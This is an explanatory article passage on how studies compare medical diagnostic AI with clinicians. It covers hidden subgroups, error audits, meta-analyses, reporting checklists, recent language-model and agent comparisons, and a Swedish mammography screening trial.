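The best kind of overlap between an AI and a radiologist depends on how their readings are combined. Mastrianni and colleagues analyse a "rule-out" arrangement, in which the AI dismisses some scans before a radiologist sees them. A patient then counts as diseased only if both say so, and a cancer missed by either goes undetected. They show mathematically that this works best when the two score diseased patients alike and healthy patients differently. The opposite holds for "rule-in", where a positive call from either is enough. Results from three sets of mammography data were consistent with the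 theory. A single figure for how often a model and a radiologist agree therefore helps little in choosing between the two arrangements.

### Hidden subgroups and error audits

A paired table for the whole test can still hide a type of patient whom the classifier or the clinician regularly misdiagnoses. Researchers call this hidden stratification. The collapsed-lung classifier described earlier had an overall AUC of 0.87, which looked respectable because 80% of the diseased patients in the test already had a chest tube, and those without one were too few to lower it much.

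*Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues, 2019), an early account of that work, describes several ways to find such groups. Specialists can list the important types of a disease in advance and label the test cases accordingly, but this protects only against problems they thought of. In an error audit, a specialist looks for patterns in the model's mistakes, which can reveal unexpected problems but may miss a rare group. Software can also cluster similar cases and compare the clusters' error rates. For collapsed lungs, clustering mostly separated cases with a chest tube from those without one. Chest tubes appeared in 84% of the cases in the low-error cluster and 17% in the high-error one. On a set of bone X-rays, clustering found nothing useful.

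Oakden-Rayner, Gale and colleagues (2022), in *Validation and algorithmic audit of a deep learning system*, audited a model that detects hip fractures. On 400 X-rays, half of them with fractures, the model had an AUC of 0.994, compared with 0.969 for five radiologists, and it had higher sensitivity and specificity than any doctor tested. Part of the model's lead came from a scoring rule that counted "likely fracture, needs further imaging" as a failure to find the fracture. Counting those answers as positive raised the radiologists' AUC to 0.985.

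The researchers first checked the model's performance by age, sex, and the type and position of the fracture, and found nothing alarming. A radiologist then reviewed all ten of its errors. Three were in patients with abnormal bones, caused by Paget's disease (a disorder that deforms bone) or a badly misshapen hip joint. Only six patients in the test had such bones, so the model's error rate among them was 50%, compared with 2.5% overall. It also missed a fracture in which the bone had visibly shifted out of place, which a radiologist would be unlikely to do. Lauren Oakden-Rayner, the lead researcher, says in the University of Adelaide's *Algorithmic audit for safer medical AI systems* (2022) that these problems "were only detected via audit".

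Six patients are too few to establish an error rate, and the researchers defined the group after seeing the mistakes. They present the audit as a search for possible dangers rather than a statistical test. The method comes from *The medical algorithmic audit* (Liu, Glocker and colleagues, 2022), which focuses on the worst mistake a system could make rather than its best performance. Before looking at any errors, auditors describe the system's intended use and list the ways it might fail and the consequences.

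The patients at one hospital can also be a subgroup. On 81 X-rays from Stanford, the hip model's AUC was still 0.98, but its sensitivity at the threshold chosen in Adelaide fell from 95.5% to 75%.

Hospitals often don't record the feature that defines a failing group. *Recommendations on compiling test datasets for evaluating artificial intelligence solutions in pathology* advises labelling relevant subgroups within the test set, and notes that performance can differ between them by more than 20%. But *Beyond Metadata* (2026) warns that clinically important groups don't always match the information developers have. Automatic searches for failing groups can also miss them, according to *Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis* (2026). These searches usually cluster cases by the model's internal representation of each image. A model learns during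 training to discard differences that seem irrelevant to the diagnosis, such as how the scanner produced the image, so the representation may lack the difference that causes the errors.

Clinicians also have hidden subgroups on which they do poorly, but the hip audit reviewed individual errors only for the model. The radiologists' subgroup scores suggest that they did poorly on different cases from the model. They did slightly better than the model on the nine subtlest fractures and worse on the severely displaced ones, partly because of the scoring rule. Reviewing their errors in the same way would show whether they read the six abnormal hips correctly. If they did, a hospital could send patients with known bone disease straight to a radiologist and use the model for the rest.

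## What the comparisons have found so far

Researchers who pool comparisons of models and clinicians usually find the two about equally accurate. They also tend to judge most of the studies weak, so the finding deserves less trust than you would expect from the number of studies.

### Pooling the early imaging studies

The best-known early estimate comes from the 2019 review *A comparison of deep learning performance against health-care professionals in detecting diseases*. Pooling the 14 studies that tested both sides on the same patients from outside the training data gave these results:

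| | Models (95% interval) | Health professionals (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 87.0% (83.0 to 90.2) | 86.4% (79.9 to 91.0) |
| Specificity | 92.5% (85.1 to 96.4) | 90.5% (80.6 to 95.7) |

The researchers called the models "equivalent" to the professionals, but that word is too strong because the intervals allow for a difference of several percentage points in either direction.

The pooled figures also come from each study's best confusion matrix. A study often publishes several matrices, for different versions of the model, thresholds or readers, and the researchers kept the one with the highest accuracy. Part of a top score is luck, as with the eight models in the head impulse study. Suppose a study tests eight versions of a model on 100 patients, and each version is truly 85% accurate. If their errors were independent, the best of the eight would score about 90% on average.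 The gain is smaller in practice because all eight judge the same patients. Readers' scores are inflated in the same way if a study lists readers individually, but not if it publishes only their average. Keeping the best matrix therefore favours whichever has more matrices, the model or the readers.

Choosing by accuracy also favours high thresholds when disease is uncommon. The hypothetical classifier from the first section is 93% accurate at a threshold of 0.7 and 89% accurate at 0.3. Choosing by accuracy would therefore mean using 0.7, which finds 50 of the 100 diseased patients, instead of 0.3, which finds 80.

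The pooled figures therefore reflect near-best performance by both the classifiers and the professionals. They may still understate the professionals' performance where a study averaged its readers' sensitivities and specificities.

### Claims that went further than the studies

In *Artificial intelligence versus clinicians*, Nagendran, Chen and colleagues (2020) reviewed how researchers had designed such comparisons and what they had claimed. They found 81 non-randomised studies that compared deep learning on medical images with at least one expert who had not helped to set the reference standard. Only nine were prospective, meaning that researchers planned the study before collecting patients' data, and only six of those ran the model in a working clinic. The typical study had four experts. Four teams made their data public and six shared their code, so outsiders could rarely check a result.

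The abstracts gave little sign of these limits:

| What the abstract said about the model | Studies |
|---|---|
| Better than clinicians | 23 |
| Comparable or better | 13 |
| Comparable | 25 |
| Helps clinicians do better | 14 |
| Not better | 2 |
| No specific comparison | 4 |

None of the 23 abstracts that claimed superiority mentioned a need for prospective trials. Seven papers said that clinicians could already use the algorithm, but researchers had tested only two of these algorithms prospectively in a real clinic. The two "not better" results probably understate how often models fail to outperform clinicians, since a team whose model does badly has less reason to publish.

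### What the checklists ask for

Nagendran and colleagues rated 58 of the 81 studies at high risk of bias using PROBAST, a tool with 20 questions about the patients, the predictors (the data the model receives), the outcome and the analysis. PROBAST is used to assess whether a study's design could have distorted its result, whereas a reporting checklist covers only whether the paper gives outsiders enough information to judge the design. For example, a study that gave its pathologists one minute per slide would satisfy a reporting checklist on that point if the paper reported the time limit.

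These are the main checklists that apply to comparisons with clinicians or to the trials that follow them:

| Checklist | Type | Covers |
|---|---|---|
| TRIPOD | Reporting | Models that predict a diagnosis or outcome |
| STARD, STARD-AI | Reporting | Accuracy of diagnostic tests, with a version for AI |
| CLAIM | Reporting | AI in medical imaging |
| SPIRIT-AI, CONSORT-AI | Reporting | Plans for trials of AI, and their results |
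| DECIDE-AI | Reporting | Early use in clinics, including safety and how staff use the system |
| PROBAST | Bias | Models that predict a diagnosis or outcome |
| QUADAS-C | Bias | Studies that compare the accuracy of two or more tests |

PROBAST's four areas don't cover the clinicians, so a study can do well on all of them even if it compares its model with two tired trainees using unfamiliar software. QUADAS-C fits better because it treats the model and the clinician as two tests and covers whether the study gave either an advantage. *Diagnostic accuracy of artificial intelligence-assisted radiology assessment of cancer* used QUADAS-C to assess bias and CLAIM to assess reporting in 34 studies.

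Authors often ignore the reporting checklists. Nagendran and colleagues checked studies against 29 TRIPOD items and found that, for 12 of the items, fewer than half of the studies complied. New versions of the checklists also take time. STARD-AI was expected in 2021, according to its protocol, and the version for AI trials came out separately. *AI in Healthcare* reviewed the reporting guidelines for medical AI and found no universal, high-quality standard. Systematic reviewers are also inconsistent. *Artificial intelligence in clinical medicine* covers 161 systematic reviews, of which 49% assessed the risk of bias. Of those, 39% used a tool with items specific to AI, or about one in five of all the reviews.

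Abou Mrad, Conti and colleagues (2026), in *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI*, give more specific advice about the human side. They write about models that grade the output of other AI systems, but most of their requirements would suit a diagnostic comparison. Several clinicians should rate the same cases independently and without seeing the model's score. Researchers should decide beforehand how to settle disagreements, say which result counts as positive, and publish the full two-by-two table. They should also recheck a random sample of the cases on which the model and the clinicians agreed, since both may have made the same mistake. The Iraqi prostate study did not include this recheck.

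### Whether imaging studies have improved

Three later reviews, each of a single diagnostic task, suggest that the typical study has changed little. They are *Deep Learning Algorithms Versus Radiologists in Digital Breast Tomosynthesis*, *Deep learning and hybrid architectures for atypical and complex bone fracture diagnosis*, and *Deep learning models for pancreatic cancer detection on CT*. Digital breast tomosynthesis is a form of mammography that builds a three-dimensional image.

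| Review | Studies | Tested on outside patients | Prospective |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breast tomosynthesis | 13 | 8 | 1 |
| Complex fractures | 40 | 11 | 1 |
| Pancreatic cancer | 15 | 7 | 0 |

In the 2019 review, 25 of 82 studies used outside patients, and nine of the 81 studies that Nagendran and colleagues reviewed were prospective. Outside testing may have become more common in some fields, but prospective studies have not. Nine of the 13 tomosynthesis studies didn't report how experienced their radiologists were, so we can't tell what kind of clinician the model equalled or beat.

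The best studies have improved. The PI-CAI study of prostate MRI, for example, was far larger and more careful than was typical in 2019. But one good study does not make a pooled estimate reliable if the estimate also includes dozens of weak ones.

Oncology looks better, but the figures come from a selective review. In *Externally validated and clinically useful machine learning algorithms to support patient-related decision-making*, Santos and Amorim-Lopes (2025) reviewed 56 studies of cancer models, 40 of which compared the model with clinicians. These comparisons involved 499 clinicians, or about 12 per model. The review included only studies that tested the model on outside data, assessed its clinical usefulness in some way and appeared in a highly ranked journal. The two researchers read 636 papers in full to find these 56, all published between 2018 and 2022. The figures therefore describe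 the better studies of several years ago.

Santos and Amorim-Lopes also count a comparison with clinicians as evidence of "clinical utility", which they define as a tool's effect on decisions and then on patients. A comparison on archived cases measures only accuracy, the second level of Fryback and Thornbury's scale.

Small numbers remain a problem even where the models seem clearly ahead. *Performance of image-based deep learning models for aortic dissection segmentation and diagnosis* pooled four studies of a tear in the wall of the body's main artery, which can kill within hours. Sensitivity was 93% for the models and 79% for the clinicians, while specificity was 89% and 92%. By the break-even formula, if 30% of scanned patients have a tear, the models are preferable as long as a miss is more than half as bad as a false alarm, which almost any doctor would agree it is. If 1% have one,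 a miss has to be worse than about 21 false alarms, which is still plausible for a disease this dangerous. But only 13 clinicians took part, and the interval for their pooled AUC runs from 0.18 to 1.00, so little can be concluded about clinicians in general.

### Reviews of language models

Large language models have produced a much bigger literature in a shorter time. Takita, Kabata and colleagues (2025), in *A systematic review and meta-analysis of diagnostic performance comparison between generative AI*, pooled 83 studies of how well such models diagnose, published up to June 2024. The models' overall accuracy was 52%. Seventeen of the studies included physicians:

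| Compared with | Physicians' lead over the models | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| All physicians | 9.9 points | −2.3 to 22.0 |
| Non-experts | 0.6 points | −14.5 to 15.7 |
| Experts | 15.8 points | 4.4 to 27.1 |

Only the experts' lead was statistically significant. The interval for non-experts is far too wide to show that they and the models performed equally well. The 17 studies each used between 11 and 500 cases, with a median of 60. Takita and colleagues rated 76% of all 83 studies at high risk of bias, mainly because the test sets were small or because nobody outside the developer knew whether the model had trained on the cases. They also found signs of publication bias.

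Most of these studies tested GPT-3.5 or GPT-4, which newer models have long overtaken. The review is good evidence about the quality of the research, but we can learn little from it about what language models can do now.

Chen, Alyakin and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-assisted systematic review of large language models in clinical medicine*, used language models to sort through studies published between January 2022 and September 2025 and found 4,609. Of these, 1,704 used exam-style questions, 1,857 used simulated scenarios and 1,048 used data from real patients. Only 19, about one in 240, were prospective randomised trials with real patient data.

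Language models outperformed people in 33% of 1,046 head-to-head comparisons. The other 67% presumably include many draws as well as wins for people. The 33% is a share of comparisons, not an estimate of accuracy, and a comparison on 20 cases counts as much as one on 2,000. At least a quarter of the studies had samples smaller than 30, and a model that gets 80% of 30 cases right has a margin of error of about 14 percentage points. Chen and colleagues found that the result depended strongly on how realistic the task was and how much training the human participants had, as did Anriot and colleagues in their study of skin lesions.

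### Two comparisons from 2026

Newer studies test the model on a whole consultation instead of a written question. In *Towards autonomous medical artificial intelligence agents*, Ferber, Hilgers and colleagues (2026) tested MIRA, a language-model agent they had built, mainly at German university hospitals. In a simulated hospital record system, MIRA starts from a patient's main symptom, questions a second language model that plays the patient, orders tests and names a diagnosis. The cases came from the records of a Boston hospital, and every patient had one of eight conditions, such as appendicitis, pneumonia or pancreatic cancer.

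On 311 cases MIRA was right 87.8% of the time. Four board-certified physicians, who divided the cases between them, were right 78.1% of the time, and a group of four trainees and two specialists 71.1%. The published accuracies and the p-value from McNemar's test fit only one paired table for the board-certified group:

| | MIRA right | MIRA wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Physicians right | 225 | 18 |
| Physicians wrong | 48 | 20 |

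Both sides failed on 20 patients, against about eight expected by chance. Pneumonia and urinary infections were the hardest for both.

Ferber and colleagues gave the physicians the same options as MIRA, but using them can be much more work for a person. The physicians had to tick blood tests one at a time from a list of 246, without the ready-made panels that hospitals use. The real patients had each had about 36 blood measurements, of which MIRA ordered 51% and the physicians 28%. MIRA also asked for a physical examination in 97% of cases, and the physicians did so in 88%. Part of MIRA's lead may therefore come from collecting more information rather than from interpreting it better.

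Ferber and colleagues kept only patients whose emergency department diagnosis matched the one at discharge. The patients' original doctors would therefore score close to 100%, as with Microsoft's journal cases. The test also leaves out patients whose first diagnosis was wrong, for whom a better system would matter most. Every patient had one of the eight conditions, so the comparison couldn't measure how often either side would call a healthy patient ill. In a separate test on 80 constructed cases, which no physicians took, a modified MIRA recognised all 38 patients who needed admission but also admitted nine of the 42 who didn't.

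The other comparison, *Performance of Clinical AI System and Physicians and Frontier Language Models* (Nkansah, Plotnitskaya and colleagues, 2026), tested Doctorina, a commercial system for patients. Six of the paper's nine authors work for the company that makes it. The 150 invented primary care cases were in Polish and followed the mix of common diagnoses in Poland's health service data. Eight physicians, three of them trainees, each questioned 30 simulated patients by text in a single session of about six hours, without reference materials. Other doctors then scored each proposed set of tests and treatment, and the scores are converted here to a scale from 0 to 100.

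| | Right main diagnosis | Tests | Treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physicians | 57.0% | 66.9 | 61.2 |
| Doctorina | 82.0% | 89.4 | 83.7 |
| Kimi K3 | 78.7% | 86.4 | 82.4 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 74.0% | 90.3 | 86.6 |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 70.7% | 80.5 | 73.2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 66.7% | 72.1 | 62.9 |

The scoring doctors could see whether an answer came from a physician or from Doctorina, which could have biased their scores, especially those for tests and treatment, which depend on opinion. The researchers also chose their main outcome after the study had begun, and Doctorina's development lead determined which two of its four runs were eligible. The second eligible run gave Doctorina nearly the same advantage in diagnosis, 23.7 points instead of 25, so the choice between those two made little difference.

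The gap between Doctorina and the physicians was cut in half when any diagnosis that the case authors had listed as reasonable counted as correct. Doctorina then scored 97.3% and the physicians 85.0%. In 23 cases, Doctorina named the right disease but scored below "good" for its tests or its treatment.

These weaknesses probably don't explain the whole lead. General-purpose models from four other companies, told only to pretend to be a doctor, also did better than the physicians. But the physicians worked in a chat window for six hours, with about 12 minutes per case, and the result applies to them under those conditions. MIRA's and Doctorina's developers tested their own systems, as Microsoft's researchers did. An independent team would have less reason to prefer a design that suits the system.

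### From a reader study to patients

A trial can show whether a result from archived cases holds in a clinic. Nagendran and colleagues describe two early trials. In one, researchers in China randomly assigned 350 children at eye clinics to have cataracts diagnosed by an AI system or by senior consultants. The system was 87% accurate and the consultants 99%, though the system had been 98% accurate in an earlier, non-randomised test. In the other, 1,058 patients had a colonoscopy with or without software that signals a polyp in real time. Doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancer, in 29% of patients with the software and 20% without it. With the software, they also found more than twice as many hyperplastic polyps, which are usually harmless.

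The largest recent example is a randomised trial of about 106,000 women in Swedish breast screening, reported in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers et al., 2026). In one group, two radiologists read each mammogram, which is the normal practice. In the other, software marked suspicious areas and sorted the mammograms by risk, so that one radiologist read most of them and two read the riskiest. Sensitivity was 80.5% with AI support and 73.8% without it, and false alarms were no more common with it.

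This trial compares two ways of organising the work. It doesn't show whether the software reads mammograms better than a radiologist, because no woman depended on the software alone. The group using software could have better results even if the software was less accurate than every radiologist, as long as it directed their attention well. Its results could also be worse if the radiologists ignored the software's marks, even if the software had outperformed all of them in a reader study.

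Sensitivity also means something slightly different here. Nobody knows every cancer in 106,000 women, so the researchers divided the cancers found at screening by that number plus the cancers diagnosed before the next screening. Cancers diagnosed between screenings were 12% less common with AI, a difference that chance could explain. Together, the published figures imply the following, for groups of equal size:

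| | Found at screening | Diagnosed between screenings | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without AI | 282 | 100 | 73.8% |
| With AI | 363 | 88 | 80.5% |

Radiologists found about 81 more cancers at screening for every 12 fewer diagnosed between screenings. Some of the 81 would probably have been found at the next round, when treatment might have been harder, and some might never have caused trouble. The trial is strong evidence that AI support helps find more cancers, but so far weaker evidence that it spares women a later diagnosis. AI support also cut the radiologists' reading workload by 44% in interim results, according to a report by ecancer (2026).

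Results from other settings show why the combination needs a trial. *Artificial stupidity or logimorphism?* summarises a review by Vaccaro and colleagues of 106 experiments, not all of them medical. People with AI did better than people alone in 85% of the studies, but on average the combination did slightly worse than the better of the two working alone. *No significant differences between large language model prompting strategies and human experts* describes a randomised trial by Goh and colleagues in which access to a language model did not make physicians' diagnoses more accurate, even though the model alone outperformed them. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Human–large language model collaboration in clinical medicine*, call the evidence on such collaboration preliminary and recommend trials in real workflows, with the plan published in advance.

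### Claiming that a model outperforms doctors

Drogt, Milota and colleagues (2024) argue in *Ethical guidance for reporting and evaluating claims of AI outperforming human doctors* that such claims often lack specificity, context and a basis in evidence, and that existing reporting checklists need an ethical supplement. For example, "AI outperforms doctors" is not specific enough as a claim about the Doctorina study. A defensible version would be that the system agreed with the case authors' diagnoses more often than eight physicians in Poland did, when all of them worked by text on invented cases and the physicians had no reference materials.

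Loose wording matters because it spreads to news coverage. *The AI doctor will see you now* examined coverage in *The Guardian*, *The Daily Telegraph* and *The Wall Street Journal* and found a tendency to present AI as outperforming human expertise. The paper raises the concern that this places the systems beyond criticism. A patient who reads such a headline can't tell that the doctors in the study worked without patients' histories.

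The opposing worry is that strict demands keep useful tools away from patients. *Artificial stupidity or logimorphism?* warns against double standards and notes that people and language models can be useful without being infallible. Hospitals have never required each radiologist to beat a panel of colleagues in a blinded study before starting work. Waiting for trial results also has drawbacks. The Swedish researchers had to follow women until the next screening round to count the cancers found between rounds, and language models change so quickly that a trial may report on a version no longer in use.

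This objection is stronger against some demands than others. Hiding the source of each answer from the scoring doctors, fixing the main outcome beforehand and publishing the full confusion matrix would have added little time to the Doctorina study, whereas a randomised trial can add years. Abou Mrad and colleagues propose requiring more evidence when a change could do more harm, affect more patients or be harder to reverse. On that principle, a blinded comparison and careful monitoring could be enough for software that suggests a second look and is easy for a doctor to overrule. Software that decides alone which mammograms no radiologist will see needs a trial first, because a cancer it misses may go unnoticed for years.
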